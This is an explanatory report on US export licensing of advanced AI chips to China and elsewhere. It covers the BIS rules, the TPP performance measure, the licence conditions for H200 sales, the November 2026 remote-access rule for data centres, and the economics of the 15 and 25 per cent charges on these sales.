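# How Licence-Based Export Controls on AI Chips Change Company Behaviour and Compliance Effort

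## What does an export licence require of a chip company?

An export licence is the government permission a company needs to ship a controlled item to a particular destination or buyer, or for a particular use. Since October 2022, the United States has relied mainly on licences to decide who abroad may have its most powerful AI chips, the processors used to train and run AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the rules and decides on licence applications. The rules most affect American chip designers, especially Nvidia and its smaller rival AMD, and their sales to China.

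In the first years, BIS refused, or was expected to refuse, nearly all such sales. Since 2025 the government has offered some licences with detailed conditions and has claimed a share of the money from the sales. Critics argue that this kind of system makes engineers, lawyers and managers spend time on compliance that they would otherwise spend on making better chips. Judging that claim requires knowing who must do what, and at which point in a sale.

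### Who applies for the licence

Several companies handle an AI chip before it is used. A company such as Nvidia designs the chip, and a foundry, usually TSMC in Taiwan, manufactures it under contract. A packaging company (known in the trade as an OSAT) may assemble and test it. A server maker builds the finished chips into computers, often eight to a machine. A data centre operator buys the machines and either uses them or rents out computing time to a final user, who may be in another country and never own a chip.

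Whoever moves the item generally has to obtain the licence, whether they export it from the United States, re-export it from one foreign country to another, or transfer it within a foreign country. Nvidia applies for the chips it ships, and a server maker in Taiwan applies for the finished machines it ships to a controlled destination. A controlled chip remains subject to US rules even when it is built into a foreign-made board or server, as the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) points out.

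US export controls can apply to a chip made in Taiwan. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions On Semiconductors And Advanced Computing*, they cover items of US origin, items shipped from the United States, foreign products with more than a minimum share of US content (generally 25 per cent), and certain foreign products that are the "direct product" of US technology or production equipment. The last category is very broad because most advanced chipmaking uses American software or machinery at some stage.

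In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gave foundries and packagers their own duties. They must now presume that certain advanced chips are controlled data-centre chips unless the designer has a recognised status or the manufacturer can show otherwise. A company that makes chips designed by others therefore has to investigate the customer as well as the design.

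Data centre operators were the last to come under the licence requirements. For several years Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the best chips but could apparently rent time on them in Malaysia or Singapore, as the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes. BIS had advised that supplying computing capacity was not an export under its rules, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Under the rule of November 2026, an operator that starts renting more than a set amount of computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies needs a licence even though no hardware moves, because BIS treats the change of use as a transfer. BIS also maintains that some of the earlier renting already required a licence. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the agency's claims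 about past deals contestable.

The final user normally applies for nothing. Its ownership, however, can determine whether everybody further up the chain has to.

### How BIS decides which sales need one

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) lets the government regulate exports of "dual-use" goods, meaning civilian goods that also have military or similar uses. BIS applies the Act through the Export Administration Regulations and a list of controlled items. AI chips are listed under entry 3A090, and computers that contain them under 4A090. A company first determines whether its product meets the technical description in an entry.

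The company then looks up the destination, because a chip that needs a licence for China may need none for a close ally. BIS sorts countries into groups. The most important here is D:5, which consists of countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. In October 2023 BIS extended the chip controls beyond China and Macau, to 43 countries by the count in Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023).

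An export to a permitted destination may still need a licence, because separate rules cover the buyer and the use. A chip bound for a Chinese company's subsidiary in a third country has needed a licence since November 2023, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) repeated this in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). BIS also keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence, which it usually refuses. The data-centre control of November 2026 is an end-use rule, and it applies in any foreign country if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, how the chips will be used there. A company can find a chip's performance on a datasheet, but it has to ask customers who owns them. These buyer and use rules therefore create most of the work in know-your-customer checks, which establish who a customer is,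 who owns it and how it will use the product.

When a sale needs a licence, its chance of approval depends on the review policy. Under a presumption of denial, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) refuses an application unless there is an exceptional reason to grant it. Under case-by-case review, officials judge each application on its merits. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) adopted a third policy, a presumption of approval, for many destinations outside the arms-embargo group, provided that the buyer had no parent company in that group.

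These policies change companies' behaviour before the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviews any application. Some lawyers describe a presumption of denial as "effectively barring" exports, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). BIS also appears to think that this presumption discourages companies from applying. In its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS moved certain China sales to case-by-case review and forecast 100 more applications a year, because it expected companies to be more likely to apply when refusal is not the starting point. If the forecast is roughly right, the number of refused licences understates the effect of a strict policy, since many companies never apply.

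The route of a shipment can affect its chances of getting a licence. Under the January 2026 rule, an Nvidia H200 shipped to China from the United States can qualify for case-by-case review, while the same chip sent to the same buyer directly from Taiwan still faces a presumption of denial.

### How the rules measure a chip

To decide which chips are powerful enough to control, BIS uses a measure called total processing performance, or TPP. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, give the formula:

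TPP = 2 × MAC TOPS × bit length

A multiply-accumulate (MAC), the basic step of AI arithmetic, multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. MAC TOPS is a chip's theoretical peak speed in trillions of MACs per second. The formula includes a factor of 2 because each MAC contains two operations. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip handles. Chips work faster on shorter, less precise numbers, so multiplying by bit length makes speeds at different precisions comparable. If a chip supports several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

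Take the H200. Nvidia lists its speed at 8 bits as 3,958 trillion operations per second. A footnote in the datasheet from Nvidia (2023) adds that this figure is "with sparsity", a shortcut that speeds up the work when at least half of the values in the data are zeros. TPP counts only dense data, without the shortcut, and a Nvidia datasheet for the older H100, which has the same headline figure, explains that the true speed is then half as high. That leaves 1,979 trillion operations, or 989.5 trillion multiply-accumulate steps:

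TPP = 2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832

At 16 bits the H200 performs half as many operations on numbers twice as long, so its TPP is again 15,832. The November 2026 rule sets its data-centre threshold at 12 million TPP in total, which equals about 758 chips at that rating. This is close to TechCrunch's estimate of about 750 H100s or H200s, cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

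A data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more falls in the most tightly controlled category, and the H200's TPP is more than three times that. Chips with a lower TPP can also fall in this category if they have a high performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The density threshold at a TPP of 1,600 is 5.92, so a chip with exactly that TPP is in the category if its area is about 270 square millimetres or less.

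TPP does not account for memory performance. The H100 and H200 have the same TPP, but the H200 has a memory bandwidth of 4.8 terabytes per second, compared with 3.35 for the H100. Memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip moves data to and from its memory, matters a great deal in running large models. The January 2026 rule therefore limits case-by-case review to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6.5 terabytes per second. Designers can also use published limits like these to work out exactly how much performance to remove.

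### Bans, licences, conditions and charges

News reports and some research fail to distinguish between four instruments that work differently. For example, Del Sozzo and colleagues write that the regulation of October 2022 prevented the export of Nvidia's A100 and H100 to China. Legally, the regulation required companies to get a licence to export these chips, though they had little hope of getting one.

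Under a ban no application can succeed, so a company can only leave the market or develop something that the ban does not cover. Under a licence requirement, it must decide whether a sale is worth applying for, given the odds of approval and the delay. If the licence is conditional, the company must also decide whether the sale would still be profitable after meeting the conditions, which include everything that it or the buyer must do, prove or promise. A charge takes part of the proceeds, and the company must decide how much to sell, at what price, and whether other customers would now pay better.

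An H200 sold to China in 2026 comes under three of the four. Lawyers distinguish them because ECRA forbids the government to charge a fee in connection with a licence application. The administration therefore collects its 25 per cent as an import tariff when the chips enter the United States for testing on their way to China. The Congressional Research Service considers the legality of this arrangement debatable.

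The main steps since 2022 were these:

| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | BIS introduces controls on AI chips for China. They cover chips that exceed both a TPP limit and a limit on the speed of their connections to other chips. |
| October 2023 | BIS replaces the connection-speed test with performance density, adds countries, and extends the controls to Chinese-headquartered companies elsewhere. |
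| April 2025 | The government tells Nvidia that it needs a licence to sell China the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to fit the 2023 limits. |
| August 2025 | Nvidia and AMD agree to pay the government 15 per cent of their revenue from licensed China sales. |
| December 2025 | President Trump announces that Nvidia may sell the H200 to China in return for a 25 per cent payment. |
| January 2026 | The 25 per cent tariff takes effect, and BIS moves the H200 and similar chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. |
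| November 2026 | BIS extends licensing to data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. It also formally withdraws the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing scheme that it never enforced. |

The controls have loosened as well as tightened. Del Sozzo and colleagues compared the TPP of the best Nvidia chip available in the United States with that of the best one Nvidia could export. The domestic chip's TPP was 3.54 times as high under the 2022 limits and 23.6 times as high under the stricter limits in place by 2025. The decision on the H200 brought the ratio back to 3.54. That last figure assumes that buyers can get the H200, but BIS decides on licences case by case and may refuse them.

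### How licensing could reduce innovation

Compliance effort means the staff, money, management time and engineering that a company uses to meet export rules. Innovation means the creation of new or better products and processes, and the knowledge behind them. Researchers can't observe innovation directly, so they use indirect measures such as research spending, patents and the measured performance of new products. Congress considered the tension between compliance effort and innovation when it wrote ECRA, which treats American technological leadership as itself a matter of national security. The Act also requires BIS to report each year on how its controls affect that leadership, as one company or trade group reminded the agency in comments on the 2022 rule.

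Licensing could reduce innovation in three ways, one of which is by reducing revenue. Chip companies fund research largely from sales, so a refused licence, or a charge on a granted one, may leave them less to spend on it. The size of the reduction depends on whether the company can sell the same chips to another customer. When factories are full and customers are waiting, losing a Chinese order may cost a chip designer very little.

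Export controls can also divert staff and management time from other work. In comments on the 2022 rule, companies told BIS that it affected tens of millions of items, each of which needed marking, analysis or other handling. They also warned that firms might over-comply, giving up lawful business for fear of breaking a rule they did not fully understand. BIS denied that only a handful of experts could follow the text, but it did simplify parts of it. The commenters had an interest in lighter rules, and the number of items does not show how many hours the work takes. It is also far from clear that the people who do this work would otherwise have designed chips. Having a lawyer read ownership records does not take an engineer off a project, although the lawyer's salary comes out of the same budget.

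Export controls can divert engineers from improving chips, even while a company's revenue rises. Nvidia's A800 and H800 were essentially existing chips with some capabilities cut back to fit the 2022 limits, and the engineers who made those cuts were not improving chips while they did so.

The routes can also have opposite effects. A conditional licence adds paperwork compared with either free trade or a ban. It reduces a company's sales relative to free trade, but it allows sales that a ban would block, and those sales can pay for research. Whether licensing moves effort away from innovation therefore depends partly on the realistic alternative, which for advanced chips bound for China has usually been refusal.

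## What conditions come with a licence, and what work do they create?

Under the rule of 15 January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security reviews an application to sell H200s to China case by case only if the exporter provides certain certifications or commits to provide them before shipping. Otherwise the presumption of denial applies. An exporter that meets every condition may still be refused, so a company can do much of this compliance work without making a sale.

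BIS said it wanted more information about the chips leaving the country and wanted to keep China's advanced computing capability from exceeding that of the United States. It also wanted to stop Chinese orders from taking up factory capacity that would otherwise serve American customers. This last aim, which concerns industrial supply as much as military risk, explains the rule's most unusual conditions.

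### What the exporter certifies

AMD's MI325X, like the H200, falls within the rule's limits on TPP and memory bandwidth. Each condition makes some kinds of behaviour more profitable:

| Condition | Who does the work | Evidence for BIS | Behaviour it rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance below both limits | Exporter's engineers | Five specifications, including peak power use, and reasons for any change since launch | Selling the same version everywhere |
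| US shipment figures | Exporter's sales staff | Number of units shipped to commercial customers for use in the United States | Recording where customers install their chips |
| No delay to US orders | Exporter's supply planners | Data on supplies and orders | Selling surplus stock |
| No diversion of foundry capacity | Exporter, with help from its foundry | Data on production | Using production lines with spare capacity |
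| Volume cap | Exporter | Total TPP shipped to US users and to China | Selling more of the same chip at home |
| No military, weapons-related or blacklisted users | Exporter and buyer | Exporter's confirmation, which also covers remote users | Avoiding buyers with unclear ownership |
| Know-your-customer checks and site security | Buyer | Descriptions of both | Choosing large, well-documented buyers |
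| Disclosure of remote users | Buyer | List of intended users from eight countries | Selling to firms that use the chips themselves |
| Independent testing | US laboratory | Certificate before export | Shipping large, uniform batches |

The performance condition takes little work because a designer already has the figures. The two supply conditions are much harder to meet. The exporter has to show that filling a Chinese order will not delay any existing or new order from a US customer for use in the United States. The requirement covers all of the exporter's advanced chips, so Nvidia could have to hold back H200s for China because a US customer was waiting for a newer model. Because it also covers new orders, the obligation continues after BIS grants the licence.

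BIS allows for "normal lead times" but does not define them. If customers usually wait six months for a chip, an order that arrives in six months is presumably on time. That gives a company some reason to quote long waits, although it would risk losing customers to a rival if it did so too freely.

An exporter must certify that its Chinese orders will not divert foundry capacity that would otherwise have gone to similar or more advanced chips for users in the United States. This includes other companies' chips. Nvidia knows what it has ordered from TSMC, but it may not know what TSMC would have made for another customer on the same production line. The foundry is better placed to judge, so the exporter needs its cooperation to support the certification. BIS would also find the claim hard to check. The certification should be easy to make when factories have spare capacity, but an exporter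 may be unable to make it honestly when they are full.

### How the volume cap works

For each chip model, BIS limits the total computing power (measured as total processing performance, or TPP) exported to China and Macau to half of what has been shipped to US customers for use in the United States. The US total covers shipments from when the model first went on sale there to the date of the licence application. The rule's introduction describes the cap in terms of products shipped, while the binding text uses TPP, but the result is the same for identical chips.

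Suppose that Nvidia had shipped 600,000 H200s to users in the United States by the date of its application. This is an invented figure. At a TPP of 15,832 per chip:

US total = 600,000 × 15,832 = 9.50 billion TPP

Limit for China = 9.50 billion ÷ 2 = 4.75 billion TPP

4.75 billion ÷ 15,832 = 300,000 chips

One chip may therefore go to China for every two shipped to US users, so China can receive at most a third of the two countries' combined total. Only chips for use in the United States count towards the allowance, so sales to other countries don't count, and neither does an American cloud company's purchase for a data centre in Europe.

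The H200 is ageing, and American buyers are moving to newer chips. Past US sales still count towards the allowance, so it does not shrink as US demand fades, but it almost stops growing. If US users bought only 20,000 more H200s in the following year, Nvidia's total allowance would rise from 300,000 to 310,000, regardless of Chinese demand. If Nvidia had already used the first 300,000, it could ship only 10,000 that year.

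The cap can also be hard to reconcile with the ban on delaying US orders. Strong American demand for the H200 raises the Chinese allowance but leaves fewer chips to fill it, while weak demand frees chips for China but adds very little to the allowance. Exporting is easiest when a product has sold heavily in the United States and demand there has since fallen, provided the foundry can still make it without displacing newer products.

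An exporter that has reached its limit has a reason to discount the chip at home. If one more sale to China would earn $10,000 in profit, the company could lose up to $5,000 on each of two extra US sales and still break even. In practice the discount would probably have to be smaller, because customers who would have paid full price would ask for it too. The company could also wait, since a later application counts US sales up to a later date. It may therefore do better by filing several applications over time than by filing one early.

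A chip version made specially for China would have an export allowance of zero if no American customer had bought it, because BIS identifies the product by its specifications and compares exports with US sales of the same product.

It is unclear whose exports count towards the limit, because the text refers to the total exported to China or Macau without restricting this to the applicant's shipments. If Nvidia and several server makers all applied to export H200s, each might need the others' sales figures, which competitors or suppliers would be reluctant to share.

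### What the buyer has to disclose

The exporter must get much of the remaining evidence from the buyer. The buyer describes how it checks its customers and how it protects the building, and the exporter passes both descriptions to BIS. If the buyer rents out computing time, it must also list any intended remote users that are located in, or have their headquarters or ultimate parent company in, Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela.

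Because a Chinese cloud company's customers are mostly Chinese, this would give a foreign government a nearly complete list of them. A large internet company that bought the chips to run its own services would have few or no remote users to list. The condition therefore favours such buyers over cloud companies, even those whose customers are harmless.

If the buyer rents out computing time, the exporter must also verify that neither the buyer nor its cloud customers will pass model weights trained on the chips to users the licence does not name, unless BIS authorises it. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. A developer would apparently need permission before publishing its weights for anyone to download, which matters in China because many developers there release their models this way.

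The exporter therefore certifies facts about companies with which it may have no contract. It can ask for documents and refuse to sell, but it has little power to find out whether a buyer in China has left a customer off the list. BIS has said it will routinely confirm the accuracy of certifications by any methods it considers appropriate, but the rule does not specify how BIS would do this inside a Chinese data centre.

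### What the laboratory tests

Before each shipment leaves the United States, a laboratory must confirm that the chips perform as the application describes. It can test a representative sample from a batch instead of every chip, measuring TPP, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and interconnect bandwidth (how fast the chip exchanges data with other devices). The exporter then sends the laboratory's certificate to BIS.

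The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States and do the testing there. No company from China or another arms-embargoed country may control it, and it may not hold a stake in any party to the sale or gain anything from the export beyond its fee. BIS can withdraw a laboratory's qualification at any time and for any reason. Every exporter that uses the laboratory then loses access to case-by-case review until it tells BIS of a qualified replacement, so a careful exporter would have a second laboratory ready.

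Testing can detect a chip that is more powerful than its licence allows, but it provides no information about the buyer. Because the testing takes place in the United States, it also exposes chips made in Taiwan to the 25 per cent tariff.

BIS estimated that the rule would add about 28 hours of paperwork in total. It published these conditions as a final rule without first asking for comments, as ECRA permits. According to a BIS record, the rule's public docket was not open to comments and contained none. Companies therefore had no formal chance to question terms such as "normal lead times" before the conditions took effect.

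### When renting computing power needs a licence

The January conditions apply to cloud companies only indirectly, through promises the exporter makes, and only when the chips go to China or Macau. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, places duties directly on data centre operators in any foreign country. BIS argued that companies from restricted countries could use rented chips to train models that help with weapons development, cyber-espionage or disinformation.

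A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips or servers are going to a data centre that gives restricted companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

An operator can rent out up to 757 H100s, or 94 full servers of eight chips each, without crossing the limit. Newer chips have a higher TPP, so it takes fewer of them to reach it. WilmerHale calls the limit notably low and points out that the AI Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice that amount in a low-volume order without a licence.

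Computing power counts whether it goes directly "to" a restricted company or through someone else "for" one. Suppose an operator in Japan rents 700 H100s (11.1 million TPP) to a Chinese company. It then rents 60 more at the same site to a South Korean start-up, which uses them to train a model for that Chinese company. This brings the total to 12.03 million TPP, so the operator now needs a licence because of the start-up's work for the Chinese company.

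A cloud service spread over several sites can exceed the limit even if no single site does, as Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) explains. This is because BIS counts "linked data centres" together, meaning sites connected so that they share resources and workloads as a single system. Morrison Foerster suggest that operators with several sites consider separating the computing power they provide to restricted companies from the rest. That would take engineering work and could make a cloud less efficient, since operators connect sites partly so that busy ones can use idle chips elsewhere.

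An operator below the limit may still need a licence. BIS maintains that an older rule already requires one for chips exported on behalf of a restricted company, including chips for a data centre where such a company remotely uses more than half the computing power. If a site with 1,000 H100s rents 600 to one Chinese company, those chips amount to only 9.5 million TPP but make up 60 per cent of the site. An operator therefore has to track the customer's share of the site as well as the total.

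BIS exempts systems that only rank, filter or suggest products and content, such as those used by online shops and social media companies, because it considers them less dangerous. The company relying on the exemption must file a report, and the chips must run nothing else. A shopping company that used the same rented chips for recommendations during the day and to train a chatbot at night would lose the exemption. Companies therefore have a reason to keep the two kinds of work on separate machines, even when sharing machines would be cheaper.

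### What suppliers and operators must find out

Under US export rules, a supplier "knows" something if it is aware of a high probability that it is true, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). BIS now expects suppliers to find out how a foreign data centre checks its own customers. Those checks have to establish whether anyone from a restricted country directly or indirectly owns a customer. The test appears to cover control as well as ownership, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). That makes the work harder, because a shareholder register may not show who controls a company through a contract or a board seat.

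Lawyers disagree about what happens when a data centre will not or cannot answer. Holland & Knight and WilmerHale read the rule as presuming that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, as does Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Under that reading, the supplier would need a licence unless it could overturn the presumption. The National Law Review and Jones Day describe the missing information as a warning sign that the supplier must resolve before it ships, so it could look for the answer elsewhere, for example in corporate records.

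The difference may matter less in practice than on paper. A supplier risks a penalty if it ships to a data centre that withholds information. If it refuses, it loses only one sale, which matters very little when other customers are waiting. Suppliers could therefore over-comply by refusing some data centres that have lawful customers but cannot name them because of a confidentiality agreement.

A data centre operator must learn about its customers' customers. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts for computing capacity may not give operators the information or protection they need. An operator might have to renegotiate for the right to ask who benefits from the work, and perhaps to end the service if the beneficiary changes. Katten extends the advice to companies that finance data centres, because a loan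 could depend on income from a customer the operator can no longer serve.

These checks continue after delivery. Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) lists a change of use after installation among the questions operators now face. A supplier that doesn't need a licence to ship must warn the recipient that later use above the limit would require one. The operator must obtain that licence, even if somebody else imported the chips. WilmerHale adds that the rule has no exception for data centres that US companies run abroad.

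The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may soon require another ownership check. In September 2025 it extended its restrictions on certain listed companies to their affiliates, but it suspended the change that November. Its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension only until 10 January 2027. Companies that are designing their customer checks now have to decide whether to include a test that may apply within weeks.

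### The five added countries

The November rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their intended use. BIS considers the risk of diversion to prohibited users higher than normal in these countries. It judges applications case by case, partly on how well the country's government enforces export controls and cooperates with BIS, which a local company cannot influence. Holland & Knight also list a new requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies, but BIS's summary names only the other five countries.

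Chips for a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from this requirement if the supplier files monthly reports. The National Law Review's account of the reports shows how detailed they are. Each identifies:

- the parties to the transaction and their ultimate parents
- the final destination and any other end users
- the product's name, stock number and export classification
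- its TPP, the quantity and the date

The report is due on the first business day of the following month, so a supplier that delivered chips on Monday 30 November 2026 had to report them the next day. Meeting that deadline would be difficult without software that gathers the information as each sale goes through. A large supplier can spread the cost of this software over many more sales than a small one.

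The exemption gives American cloud companies an advantage in these countries. A US-owned data centre in Malaysia can receive chips while its supplier files a report, but a Malaysian-owned competitor has to wait for a licence. Both must comply with the 12 million TPP limit.

Some of the work may fall on foreign governments. BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and could respond with import restrictions or stricter licensing. In November, Malaysia's trade minister announced that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. The announcement came before BIS published the rule, so the rule did not prompt it. However, the Malaysian records could help BIS check what suppliers tell it.

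### What foundries and packagers must check

At first, manufacturers could overcome the January 2025 presumption about advanced chips in several ways. Some of these relied on a trusted factory or packaging company to attest to the finished chip's characteristics. In November 2026, BIS narrowed the options for designers based in, or with an ultimate parent in, the five added countries or several groups of countries that already faced controls. For many of these designers, the manufacturer can no longer rely on measurements of the chip, and the designer needs a recognised status.

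BIS accepts "approved" chip designers individually, while "authorized" designers qualify partly by where they are headquartered. Manufacturers now need a licence to transfer a chip in the most tightly controlled category to any destination if its designer has neither status. Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for designers based outside Taiwan and two groups of favoured countries, and singles out Israel, whose designers cannot become authorised and need individual approval.

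The National Law Review advises foundries and packagers to screen their customers again, checking the designer's location and its parent's headquarters separately. A designer in a favoured country may have a parent in an affected one. For a foundry with plenty of orders, the easiest customer to accept is a large designer that BIS has already approved. A start-up would have to seek that approval while trying to finish its first chip, and its engineers would probably have to help, because few others at a small company can explain the design.

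### The 90-day deadline and the lawyers' objections

Data centres that were already providing restricted companies with significant computing power have 90 days from 19 November 2026, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. An operator must have the licence by then, so applying promptly may not be enough if BIS is slow. Otherwise, it can stop serving the customer or stay below the limit by reducing the service to 757 H100s or fewer. Shipments already on their way when the rule took effect have a separate 30-day grace period.

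Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer say it is unclear which existing arrangements qualify for the 90 days. WilmerHale raise the more basic problem that BIS does not say which prohibition these licences would exempt an operator from. BIS warns operators without a licence of "future export restrictions" rather than an immediate penalty, which suggests its main threat is to cut off their supply of new chips.

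Companies can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027, but they must comply in the meantime. Morrison Foerster urges them to comment on the 12 million limit and on how BIS adds linked sites together. If BIS accepted their arguments, it would have only about four weeks after the comment period ends to change the rule before the 90-day deadline.

The lawyers' strongest objection is that BIS may lack authority over remote access. ECRA lets the agency control exports and transfers of goods, software and technology, and an operator that rents out computing time ships none of these to its customer. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it power over remote access, but Congress has not passed it. WilmerHale infer from this support that BIS thought it needed the new law. BIS responds that a change of use counts as a transfer.

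This objection seems weakest for new shipments, because a supplier sending servers abroad is clearly exporting goods, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has long restricted exports according to their end use. It is stronger for an operator whose chips arrived years ago and whose only change since then is a new tenant. WilmerHale also see signs of disagreement within the government about whether to issue the rule. The BIS announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), attributes the drafting to the Treasury and the National Security Council.

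BIS says that companies that exported chips for restricted companies without a licence under the older rule should report themselves, even where the restricted company was only the main remote user. The National Law Review objects that this makes some renting unlawful as far back as 2023, although the rule of that year did not expressly mention it. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) reports that BIS had told genuine data centre operators earlier in 2026 that they need not stop using installed chips for the time being. Suppliers and operators now have to go back through several years of contracts, work out each tenant's share of the computing power at the time, and decide whether to report sales they had believed were lawful.

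## How does a 15 or 25 per cent charge change what a company wants to sell?

A company that sells licensed H200s to China must meet these conditions and also pay the US government 25 per cent of the chips' value. The charge began as a deal with Nvidia and AMD. Lowenkron and Sasso (2025) reported for Bloomberg on 10 August 2025 that the two companies had agreed to hand over 15 per cent of their revenue from sales of Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308 in China to secure export licences. President Trump said the next day that he had asked for 20 per cent when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, asked him to release the H20, and that they had settled on 15, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Cut of Chip Export Revenue to China Raises Legal Questions*.

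The announcement surprised officials at BIS. Some of the agency's lawyers learned of the deal from the news, and one official said the licences did not mention it. A competitor had no text to check to see whether it would also have to pay the 15 per cent, whereas the January 2026 conditions were set out in a published rule.

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 in return for a 25 per cent charge, but he did not specify what the percentage applied to. His Proclamation 11,002 of 14 January 2026 made the charge an import tariff, which the importer owes when a chip arrives from Taiwan for its laboratory test.

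The tariff covers very few products. Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) lists two ranges:

- TPP of 14,000 to 17,500, with memory bandwidth of 4.5 to 5 terabytes per second
- TPP of 20,800 to 21,100, with memory bandwidth of 5.8 to 6.2 terabytes per second

The H200 falls in the first range. The older H100 has too little memory bandwidth for either range, so it appears to fall outside the tariff while still qualifying for case-by-case review. The H20 and MI308 are too slow for either range, and it is unclear whether the 15 per cent deal still applies to them.

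Chips for most American uses are exempt from the charge. Mayer Brown points out that a company has to pay it if it brings H200s into the United States and then sells them to any foreign customer, even one in Japan or Germany. Distributors therefore have a reason to keep stock for foreign customers outside the United States.

### Did anyone pay the 15 per cent?

It is unclear whether either company ever paid. Nvidia earned about $60 million from H20s under the August 2025 licences, according to its *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*, part of its annual report for the year to January 2026. A 15 per cent charge on that amount would have been $9 million.

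AMD had more to pay, because it recorded about $390 million of MI308 sales to China for the last quarter of 2025, on which the 15 per cent charge would be $58.5 million. BNN Bloomberg's *AMD chief says company ready to pay 15 per cent tax* (2025) reported that its chief executive, Lisa Su, said on 4 December 2025 that AMD had licences for some MI308s and was prepared to pay the charge if it shipped them. Her statement shows that AMD expected to pay, but doesn't confirm that it did.

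### What the charge does to profit

Let p be the price of a chip, c the cost of making it and t the rate of the charge. If the charge is a share of revenue, the seller's profit on each chip is:

Unit profit = (1 − t)p − c

The same expression equals (1 − t) × (p − c ÷ (1 − t)). The seller therefore chooses its price and quantity as if each chip cost c ÷ (1 − t) to make. For a chip that costs 25 to make, a 25 per cent charge has the same effect on these choices as raising the cost to 33.33.

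The table takes a chip with a price of 100 and compares a seller whose costs are low with one whose costs are high:

| | No charge | 15 per cent | 25 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit if the chip costs 25 | 75 | 60 | 50 |
| Profit if the chip costs 80 | 20 | 5 | −5 |
| Price in China that matches an uncharged sale at 100 | 100 | 117.65 | 133.33 |

The low-cost seller resembles Nvidia, whose gross margin (the share of revenue left after production costs) was 75 per cent across all its products in the quarter to July 2026. Its margin on H200s may differ. A 25 per cent charge takes a third of this seller's profit on each chip, but the seller still has a good reason to sell. The high-cost seller loses money on every sale at the same rate. Any company whose margin is smaller than the charge has to raise its price or leave the market.

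A company that buys chips at full price and resells them in servers for a modest mark-up could easily be in that position. The tariff also covers items that contain a listed chip, so a company importing a whole server for testing might owe 25 per cent on the memory, casing and power supplies too. The company would do better to import only the chips and build the server elsewhere.

The charge would matter less for chips that a company has already made than for a new batch that it is deciding whether to order. The company has already spent the production cost of existing chips, so it compares the sale with scrapping them or finding another buyer. AMD took about $440 million in net charges on MI308 inventory and related costs in 2025 because of the export controls. In the quarter when it sold $390 million of the chips to China, it also reversed about $360 million of such charges. If a company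 would otherwise scrap stock that it has written off, it is much better off selling the stock and keeping 85 per cent of the price.

### Who bears the charge?

A seller can pass on some of the charge by raising its price, but it then sells fewer chips. Consider a single seller facing demand that falls in a straight line as the price rises. Its best price lies halfway between its unit cost and the price at which nobody would buy. If the cost is 25 and the best price is 100, demand must disappear at 175. A 25 per cent charge raises the effective cost to 33.33, and the new best price is halfway between that and 175:

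New price = (33.33 + 175) ÷ 2 = 104.17

The seller raises its price by about 4 per cent and sells about 6 per cent fewer chips. The government collects 26 on each chip, of which the buyer bears about 4 and the seller about 22. Where many sellers compete on thin margins, buyers bear much more of the charge, because the price must rise until the remaining sellers cover their costs again.

Nvidia seems to have borne the whole tariff. In its report for the quarter to July 2026, Nvidia (2026) said that it had been unable to pass any of the tariff on to customers and did not expect to. This fits the model fairly well, since a high-margin seller gains little by raising its price. However, Beijing was also restricting purchases, which would have made a price increase harder, and Nvidia's prices do not generally follow short-term changes in cost.

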